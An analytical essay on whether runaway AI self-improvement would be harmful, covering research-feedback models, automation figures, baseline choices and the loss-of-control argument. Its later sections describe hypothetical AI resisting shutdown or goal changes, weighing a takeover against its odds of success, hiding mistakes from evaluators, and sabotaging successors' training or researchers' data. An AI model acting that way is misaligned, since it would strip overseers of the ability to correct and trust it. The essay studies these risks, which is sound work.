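# Would runaway AI self-improvement be bad? The case for harm and the human record it is compared with

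## What an intelligence explosion is and what the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems doing AI research, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, and reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking is now called superintelligence.

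Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term in two ways. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even when humans still do almost all the work. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The wider sense is more useful here because each generation of AI can help build a more capable one long before humans stop being involved.

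### The loop

The most prominent recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In its account, AI systems that get better and faster at research amount to a larger research workforce. That workforce builds still better systems, which enlarge it again. The paper concentrates on software, meaning algorithms, data and code, because a company can put an improved AI back to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years because they depend on factories.

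The AI research workforce could be very large. By one estimate, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). On a test of AI research skills, models produce about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, counted here as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The calculation assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's systems, but no such AI exists yet.

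Their bar for an explosion is also lower than the classic one. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "fast takeoff" as one that takes minutes, hours or days (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). A person can find a takeoff that fast absurd and still think it quite possible that a year of progress will one day happen in a month.

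### Returns to research effort

Feedback loops of this kind are common in technology. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools, but this has not caused an explosion. The outcome depends on whether the extra research labour grows faster than the research gets harder. Economists measure this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the workforce. If r is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

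Chan and colleagues model the growth rate of software quality, A, as E^λ / A^β, where E is the amount of research labour. λ expresses how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means that r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

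They take their numbers from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who examined the history of three subfields of AI and arrived at central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

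These estimates are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The 90% intervals for r in the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a value below 1, at which the loop dies out. The average λ is also oddly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers duplicate one another's work and some problems have to wait for others. A likely reason is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so the method may attribute to researchers some gains that came from more computing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upward, but they also list errors that would bias it downward, such as leaving out the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run. The historical record is therefore compatible with either an explosion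 or none. Even if r is above 1 now, it must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are the friction that r is meant to capture. Chan and colleagues discuss three more, and the evidence on each is thin.

Computing power is probably the most serious of these. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a software loop would be limited to roughly the chips that already exist. Nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. It might if small experiments predict well enough what works at large scale. Training data pose a related problem, because the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.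 Developers have partly got around this by training models on their own attempts at problems with checkable answers.

Tasks that resist automation could also limit the speedup. Speeding up one part of a process shifts the delay to the parts that are still slow, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once AI was writing most of the code. Economic models suggest that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but there are no good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

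Finally, some processes take time however clever the system planning them. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the waits are longer outside software. Luuk simulated agents searching for discoveries through trial-and-error tests of fixed duration. An ideal searcher that always picked the best available idea needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, but it illustrates why an explosion in software need not bring equally sudden advances in medicine or manufacturing.

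### How far automation has gone

Companies have automated coding further than any other part of AI research. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the gain in productivity. The automation of research itself is also advancing. In one experiment Anthropic gave AI agents the open safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

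OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the work of its agents at 3.1 working days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

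Lines of code and agent-hours measure activity, which may not lead to better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other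 developers speed up.

A doubled pace with humans still in charge is some way short of a self-sustaining loop. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the productivity gains had not reached the level an intelligence explosion requires, but the newest systems were probably getting close.

### A sceptic's case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is otherwise very optimistic about technology, thinks the loop is much too weak to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post of September 2026, Naam estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, and to become superhuman in fields like formal mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers. But Naam doubts that this will lead to a runaway loop, because diminishing returns remain even when AI does all the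 research.

Part of the case rests on OpenAI's own records. On research tasks that would take a human less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time, and their success rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, one of Anthropic's models had an 80% success rate on tasks of three hours, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. A self-sufficient AI researcher would have to string together weeks or months of such work.

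In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from experiments with many agents in parallel that extra copies solve a set of problems faster but do little to make harder problems solvable. If that is right, it weakens the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research labour, and so weakens the calculation of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months, which relies on that assumption.

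One reply comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics in that machines can check the results, and AI went from making mistakes on four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Naam had also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's findings two months later count against that claim, at least at Anthropic and on benchmarks, which Naam distrusts. They don't refute the argument from diminishing returns. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

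### Three questions

All of this bears on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Whether it would be harmful depends a good deal on alignment. An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Current systems are sometimes misaligned in small ways, for instance when they cheat on a task and misreport what they did.

People tend not to ask a third question, which is what an explosion should be compared with when judging its harm. Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, compares it with the rapid, steady progress already under way, and doubts that an explosion is obviously more dangerous. Someone else might compare it with a world in which AI stops improving and people go on governing themselves as they do now. The same explosion could seem harmful under one comparison and not under the other. The discussion below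 covers the harm and the comparison, and leaves aside how likely an explosion is.

Those who think an explosion would be bad argue that it would produce superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it reliably, and too fast for people to notice and correct mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn of lost human control, risks that grow faster than society can adapt, and power without its usual checks. In a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, 23 thought an explosion could follow once AI takes over AI research, and 20 considered such automation a severe and urgent risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark likens the attempt to flooring the accelerator on a motorway with one's eyes closed, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. On this view, human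 institutions can learn from their errors despite their faults, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct mistakes.

Critics answer that this judgement assumes a tolerable human future. People already overuse shared resources, fight wars and handle dangerous technologies carelessly, and each year without better government carries its own risk of catastrophe. Delay could also postpone medical cures by years or decades. Some critics suggest that a superintelligence might govern better than people do, perhaps even while acting on its own values. Others don't go that far. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that fear of the loop ignores trade-offs with economic growth and national security, but he opposes letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. The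 case for rule by a superintelligence needs separate evidence that human government is bad enough to make waiting dangerous and that a superintelligence would probably do better.

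## Bad compared with what: choosing the baseline

Whether an intelligence explosion would be bad depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without one. People who argue about superintelligence use at least four baselines, often without saying which.

The simplest baseline is a world without advanced AI, in which today's states, markets and treaties keep working about as well as they do now. Another is slower AI development, in which superintelligence still comes but people have years instead of weeks to study each step. A third is people continuing to govern themselves with the help of limited AI tools, which could speed up medical research or check compliance with a treaty but would never run a country. The last is an idealised humanity that reflects on what it wants, cooperates across borders, and builds superintelligence only once it knows how to do so safely.

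Suppose an intelligence explosion had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and would otherwise cure most diseases. If we compare it with today's institutions, we have to weigh that risk against the lives the cures would save. The explosion looks worse if we compare it with slower development, which might bring the same cures later and at less risk. The main losers would then be the people who die before the cures arrive. The explosion is bad almost by definition if we compare it with an idealised humanity that gets the cures and avoids the catastrophe.

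Forethought worries that self-improvement could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond, so its baseline is slower AI progress. Chan and colleagues also seem to have a slower, managed version in mind, since they want policymakers to find ways to steer and constrain an explosion and to prepare to adapt to one. The baseline is less clear for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered supergeniuses. Their plan depends on today's governments enforcing the ban until something much closer to the idealised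 humanity can end it.

Bostrom uses all four baselines in a single paper, though he usually says when he switches. He starts with never building superintelligence. In that case 170,000 people still die every day and the risk of catastrophe probably rises, so he denies that the choice is "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". Then he considers building it later. He also considers weaker AI that greatly reduces death rates. Most people now alive would then survive a long wait, so waiting would do much less harm. He thinks such AI is more likely to raise death rates at first, though, through new bioweapons or war. Finally he concedes that his models assume somebody can choose the best launch date, when in reality nobody has that control and governments might bungle a pause. This last change of baseline may matter most, because a well-run pause could be better than going ahead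 even if the pause that real governments would run is worse.

### Real institutions and ideal ones

Economists had this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government or some other non-profit body should pay for research. The economist Harold Demsetz replied in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that this didn't follow, because Arrow had shown that markets fall short of an ideal but not that a real government would do better. Demsetz called comparing real institutions with an ideal the "nirvana approach", and wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other instead. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first contestant and then gives the prize to the second without seeing them skate. The Fraser Institute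 is a free-market think tank and has its own reasons to like the argument, but one doesn't have to favor markets to accept it.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encourages three mistakes. People assume that an alternative works because the present arrangement doesn't, which he called the "grass is always greener" fallacy. They also forget what the alternative would cost. Demsetz thought that leaving a risk uninsured when insurance costs too much is no more inefficient than leaving iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to mine. Lastly, they blame an institution for human weaknesses that would appear in any other. If investors are afraid of risk, government officials probably are too.

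In a passage quoted in *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz allows that one can measure every practical option against the same ideal and choose the one that comes closest. He objected to measuring only one of them. He also did not claim to have proved that markets were best. There might well be a better arrangement, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), but until Arrow had demonstrated one, the charge of inefficiency was "premature". Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, finds a perfect example of the one-sided comparison in Demsetz's own article on property rights, published two years before his attack on Arrow.

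Opponents of an intelligence explosion choose an idealized baseline when they compare it with a humanity that takes as long as it needs to solve alignment. A real halt would require the companies and states now racing each other to stop. Governments would have to agree on the halt, catch cheats and then lift it at the right time. Bostrom lists fourteen ways this could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military projects or creating an apparatus of control that outlives its purpose.

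The case for government by superintelligence is at least as open to the objection that it compares reality with an ideal. Wars and ruined fisheries show that human government falls well short of an ideal, but they don't show that an AI would come closer. Bostrom expects superintelligence to help people avoid war and counter new weapons, but he specifies an *aligned* one, which assumes that somebody has already solved the hardest problem, alignment itself. An AI ruler with perfect information and no interests of its own is as imaginary as a humanity that always cooperates. Any real AI ruler would also have to be built by existing companies and governments, whose poor judgement was the reason for wanting to replace them.

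A fair comparison would set human institutions, as they are or as they would be under a plausible slowdown, against the AI that today's developers would probably build at the speed they are likely to build it. Nobody has seen that AI yet, so this half of the comparison rests on forecasts. Even if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to replace the existing arrangement with something untested, it isn't obvious which side that is. The answer depends on whether the existing arrangement is human government, which superintelligence would replace, or rapid AI development, which will continue unless someone stops it with a ban.

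### The reversal test

Preferring the way things are can also be an error of judgement. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the one the other group had. Psychologists call this status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect it, using the example of a safe technology that makes people more intelligent.

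Many people expect that a technology that raised human intelligence would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so. People who reject both changes must believe that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Very few of the values a quantity like this could take are local optima, so it would be surprising if the present one were. Anyone who opposes both changes should therefore be able to explain why the present level is best, and if they can't, they probably have status quo bias.

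For AI, the obvious quantity to vary is the speed of progress. Anyone who thinks an explosion would be bad should say whether progress slower than today's would be better. Many opponents would say yes, and they pass the test. People who dislike both a faster and a slower pace need to explain why the present one is best. Investment, competition and the supply of chips determine the present pace, and it would be quite a coincidence if they had arrived at the best one. Enthusiasts who oppose any law that would slow AI down should likewise say whether it would be good to go faster still by dropping the safety tests that companies now run. If that would be bad too, they also need to explain what is so good about the current speed.

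The reversal test is harder for opponents to answer when it is applied to the intelligence of those who govern. If less intelligent ministers would presumably govern worse, opponents need to explain why far more intelligent government wouldn't be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord supply part of the answer. They note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Superintelligence would also change who governs and what they want, so someone could want more intelligent ministers and still oppose a superintelligence that serves someone else's interests.

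Another way to meet the challenge is to argue that the change may be more trouble than it is worth, which could be why the United States is right to keep its old units of measurement. A further answer is that the possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord thought neither was a good reason to oppose making people more intelligent, partly because smarter people might also protect themselves better against other dangers. An intelligence explosion could do irreversible harm, so the argument from risk is stronger here, although such an explosion might also help protect people against other dangers.

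They devised a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with such answers. Applied to AI, it might go like this. An earthquake destroys half the world's advanced chip factories, and AI progress slows sharply. Suppose governments should pay to restore the old pace, and they do. Years later the factories reopen, and progress will now be faster than it was before the earthquake unless governments slow it. If slowing it would be a mistake, there is a strong case for speeding AI up today, without any earthquake. People who would have welcomed the original slowdown can reject this conclusion, because they never thought the old pace was right.

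Critics of the test mostly think it proves less than its inventors hoped. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) regards it as a good but fallible guide, and argues that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. On that view, a person could reasonably prefer to keep human self-government even if a somewhat better replacement were available. This is a real reason to keep existing institutions, but probably not a strong enough one if they are likely to destroy themselves. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked one way of meeting it. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen suggests that the bias itself may carry some adaptive wisdom. That seems least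 convincing for superintelligence, because human instincts have never been tested against it.

### How often a governor errs and how badly

Even with a realistic baseline, it is easy to compare the wrong things. For example, a hypothetical Governor A makes a serious error in 30% of decades, and each error destroys 5% of that decade's value. Governor B errs in only 2% of decades, but an error destroys all value from the start of that decade onward.

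A loses on average 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of each decade's value, so it keeps 98.5% of the possible value over any period. B keeps a decade's value only if no error has happened so far. The chance of that is 0.98 for the first decade, 0.98² for the second, and so on. Over ten decades, B keeps on average 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 8.96 decades' worth of value out of 10, or roughly 90%, which is less than A keeps even though B errs one-fifteenth as often.

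It would be hard to tell this from their records. After a century, A has probably made about three errors and there is an 82% chance that B has made none, so most observers would call B the safer governor.

So far A is better on average and also more reliable, meaning that it makes fewer disastrous errors and is better able to correct those it makes. But the option that is better on average can also be the less reliable one. Suppose that B, while still in charge, produces twice as much value per decade as an error-free A would. The table gives the average value per decade, with an error-free A counted as 100.

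| Period | A | B | B at double value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 98.5 | 95 | 190 |
| 100 years | 98.5 | 90 | 179 |
| 1,000 years | 98.5 | 42.5 | 85 |

The more productive B is far ahead for the first century and stays ahead for nearly 800 years. After that A is ahead, because by then there is about an 80% chance that B has failed.

People who fear an intelligence explosion tend to assume that humanity can recover from its own errors but might not recover from a superintelligence's. That may be right, but it needs an argument. Human governments with nuclear weapons could also make an error that nobody recovers from, and the errors of an AI that people can overrule might be repairable. Whether humans or an AI govern, a long run of small, repaired failures is little evidence of how likely a final one is.

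### Whose future counts

The choice between A and the more productive B also depends on whose interests count. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, and over that period B gives them almost twice as much value as A. Someone who cares equally about every future generation would choose A, because over an unlimited future its expected total keeps growing, while B's never exceeds 98 decades' worth of value.

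A person-affecting view counts the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later. Bostrom's 2026 model uses a person-affecting view, which is one reason its results often favour building superintelligence fairly soon. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers care about the far future. In 2003, Bostrom calculated that even very long delays could be best on an impersonal view if they made human extinction less likely. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had also planned an impersonal analysis of the launch date, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done".

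Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* framed the question fairly. One objected that most people would miss how much the conclusion depends on counting only existing people. Someone replied that the paper's subtitle states this restriction, and that societies usually base their decisions on something even narrower. The second point fairly describes how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they should behave that way.

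The standard objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. A policy that lasts for decades affects who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes which people are born. If a reckless policy leaves the people of 2150 with lives barely worth living, they can't complain that it made them worse off, because under a careful policy other people would have existed instead. A simple person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to object to the reckless policy on their behalf. According to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, a growing number of philosophers accept this kind of result, and others have built wider versions of the view that avoid it. Both developments cast doubt on how serious the objection is, but the paper presents a new dilemma that builds on the same problem.

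Counting future people favours delaying superintelligence only if humanity survives the delay and makes superintelligence safer in the meantime.

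## The argument that people would lose control

The main reason to wait is the fear that people could not control a superintelligence that somebody built today. The argument has many versions, but most of them rest on the same premises:

1. Self-improvement produces AI systems far more capable than the people who oversee them.
2. These systems pursue goals.
3. Their goals differ from what people want.
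4. Most such goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid correction.
5. People cannot correct the systems in time.
6. The result is worse than what would otherwise have happened.

Writers often leave the last premise unstated, perhaps because it seems obvious that losing control to machines would be worse than keeping it. But critics of human government attack this premise. A person could accept the other five and still think humanity would have done no better on its own.

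The most confident version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In its 2025 introduction, *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. For the first five premises to have a 90% chance of all being true, each would have to be about 98% likely given the ones before it, since 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance would be about 33%. But multiplying like this can make the danger look too small if we forget that the premises support each other. For instance, a more capable system is also harder to correct.

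Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, looked for gaps in the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of extinction or something about as bad. Grace considers the danger a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

### How much intelligence is worth

AI has tended not to stay at the human level for long. In the board game Go, according to MIRI, AI went within a year from never winning a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Computer hardware also has advantages over the brain. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how far evolution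 could enlarge the human brain. It is hard to tell from this how far AI could surpass people at persuasion or military planning, where there is no clear score to train on, but it would be odd if progress stopped exactly at the level of the best human researchers.

Grace thinks the step from intelligence to power is more doubtful. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to other people's discoveries and the institutions that let him trade with them, and hardly at all to his own intelligence. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build an atomic bomb, so there is little reason to expect an AI slightly smarter than one person to outdo them alone.

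This is a good objection to the idea that a single clever machine could seize the world, but it is much weaker against an intelligence explosion, which might produce the equivalent of millions of researchers who have read most of what people have written. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, and she accepts that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over.

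Grace's remaining objection is that power also depends on what society allows. AI systems can't vote or own property, and if their owners keep the earnings, the systems don't gradually get rich. She also points out that AI systems should be compared with people who use the best AI tools of the day, which narrows the gap as long as people can trust the tools. Both points imply that people have some say in how much power AI gets. They are less reassuring when companies compete, because giving an agent access to more of a company's computers usually makes it more useful.

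### Whether AI would pursue goals

Here, a system has a goal if it persistently acts to bring about some result, whether or not it has desires or feelings. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because a system can finish a long project only if it works around obstacles. Within a chess game, the program Stockfish does this by changing its plan whenever its opponent interferes, while still playing to win.

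Grace replies that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The extreme case is a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action scores highest on a single measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. A maximiser has some reason to take more resources whenever they would raise its score even slightly, so a great many goals would make it dangerous. But no physical system can do all the calculations that maximising requires. A system built instead from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north" might tidy a house reliably without ever searching for new ways to make houses tidy. And if maximisers are as destructive as people fear, buyers have a reason to prefer less goal-directed systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways.

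Events since 2022 have weakened this objection. Companies now sell agents that work towards an objective for hours or days and try another route when one fails, which is close to what MIRI predicted. Still, an agent that sticks to a task for days may stop as soon as somebody tells it to. The argument depends on systems that would resist being stopped, and nobody has shown that training on longer and longer tasks produces them.

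An AI whose goals extend only a few days ahead would also gain little from taking over the world, just as someone who only cares about winning their current chess game has no use for a ten-year plan to acquire better computers. Grace notes that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI that does. But an AI could still do a lot of harm in a few days, and a company that wants AI to run a research programme for years will need one with longer-term goals.

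### How wrong the goals would be

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part can make the rest nearly worthless. In one of his examples, about boredom, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might fill the future with the same perfect moment over and over.

Grace answers that human faces could be called fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet programs that learn from photographs produce faces with noses. A person writing down human values from memory might well leave out boredom, but an AI that learns from a vast number of examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, which might be fine. People's values also differ. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it shaped would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by other people.

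One reply is that an AI can know what people value, well enough to pass an ethics exam, without pursuing it. Developers adjust a modern AI until its behaviour scores well in training rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour there. MIRI compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food that once led them to nourishing meals and now leads them to junk food.

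Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it happens in practice. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The AI had learned a slightly wrong goal, which was harmless in this case.

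The experiment therefore fits Grace's view as well as MIRI's. If training produces goals close to the intended ones, more data should bring them closer. But training might sometimes produce a system with unrelated goals that behaves well only to avoid being retrained. Grace accepts that the error in its goals could then be any size. Good test results would also be poor evidence that a system has the intended goals, since this kind of system would pass the tests.

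### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to do some of the same things, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Philosophers call these instrumental goals, because a system pursues them as a means to something else. Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

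An AI that runs a paper-clip factory would have a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, even without an instinct for survival, because it couldn't make paper clips once unplugged. It would also have a reason to stop the owner from giving it a new goal, such as making staples, because it would then make fewer paper clips.

But a reason can be too weak to act on. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might help with that, but it would be so hard and take so many resources that the idea is laughable. She thinks the same is true of almost every human goal. Whether it is true of an AI's goals depends on what the AI could get by other means and how likely it would be to succeed in taking control.

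Suppose an AI can achieve 90% of its goals by working within the rules. Seizing control would achieve all of them, but a failed attempt would achieve none, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the AI can achieve only 10% within the rules, any chance above 10% is enough. An intelligence explosion would raise the chance of success, so goals that don't justify a takeover today could come to justify one. An AI with modest, easily satisfied goals might still have no reason to try. Smaller acts of resistance, such as hiding a mistake from an evaluator, sacrifice very little, so they can be worthwhile long before a takeover is.

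### Whether AI would refuse to improve itself

Most lists of instrumental goals include self-improvement, since a more capable system can achieve more of almost anything. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this is wrong for any AI that hasn't yet learned how to align other AI. If people should fear building something more capable than themselves because its goals may differ from theirs, an AI should fear it for the same reason. ("Fear" is shorthand here. The system only has to act as if it were avoiding a threat to its goals.)

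Salib also uses the example of an AI that people train to make paper clips. Because the AI earns its rewards by bending metal, it comes to pursue bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor finds that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to pursue casting. It makes more paper clips, but it uses up metal that the first AI would have bent. The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor, because nobody knows how to find a goal among the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.

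Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it learns to do so, to recognise the danger and to align a successor. Salib thinks it is by far the most likely that AI will learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve itself, and then to align a successor, because almost everyone can understand the danger, a few people can improve AI, and nobody can align a superintelligence. An AI of roughly human ability would then put off improving itself until it had solved alignment, which would give people a chance to solve it first. Salib adds that AI systems might find it easier than rival companies to agree on a pause, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code.

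One objection is that some improvements, such as running on faster chips or making copies of itself, seem safe for an AI. Salib answers that faster chips might mean building a factory, which people would probably notice, and that each copy might pursue its own success at the expense of the others. These answers work better against large improvements than against small ones, and many small improvements could still add up to a large one.

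A bigger problem is that companies, not AI systems, currently decide whether to build the systems' successors, and they train models to help. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people giving only broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. Today's models may not have goals stable enough to be worth protecting, in which case Salib's argument doesn't apply to them yet.

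If later models do have such goals and resist, that isn't very reassuring. Salib suggests they might corrupt researchers' data or plant bugs to keep people from building better AI. This would prevent an intelligence explosion, but people would already have lost control of their own research. The argument also works only if alignment is hard and AI systems protect their goals, so it shouldn't much reassure anyone who shares Grace's doubts about those premises.

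### Catching mistakes in time

People could live with some misalignment if they could notice and fix it. MIRI doubts they will be able to, because some problems appear only once a system is capable enough for a failure to be fatal. Companies already find misbehaviour in weaker models and train it away, but MIRI argues that such training may change a model's behaviour without changing its goals, and may make dangerous reasoning harder to detect.

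Grace raises the more hopeful possibility that people will give important jobs to other people or to simpler tools, because AI they can't trust is worth less to them. This should slow the handover of control where the advantage of using AI is small, but in AI research the advantage could soon be enormous.

All of this would also be true of a superintelligence that people built slowly and by hand, but self-improvement makes the problem harder. As AI takes over more of the research, people will have fewer chances to spot problems, and Chan and colleagues warn that people may lose the expertise to fix them.

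Flaws could also pass from one generation to the next, since a misaligned system that helps to train its successor might sabotage the training. In October 2026, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour by its models could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future ones. It also said that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies have legal reasons to mention every possible risk in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely this is. But small risks add up over many generations. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody caught, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations.

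People would also have less time to notice problems. METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a company would make more than two years' worth of progress at today's pace in that time.

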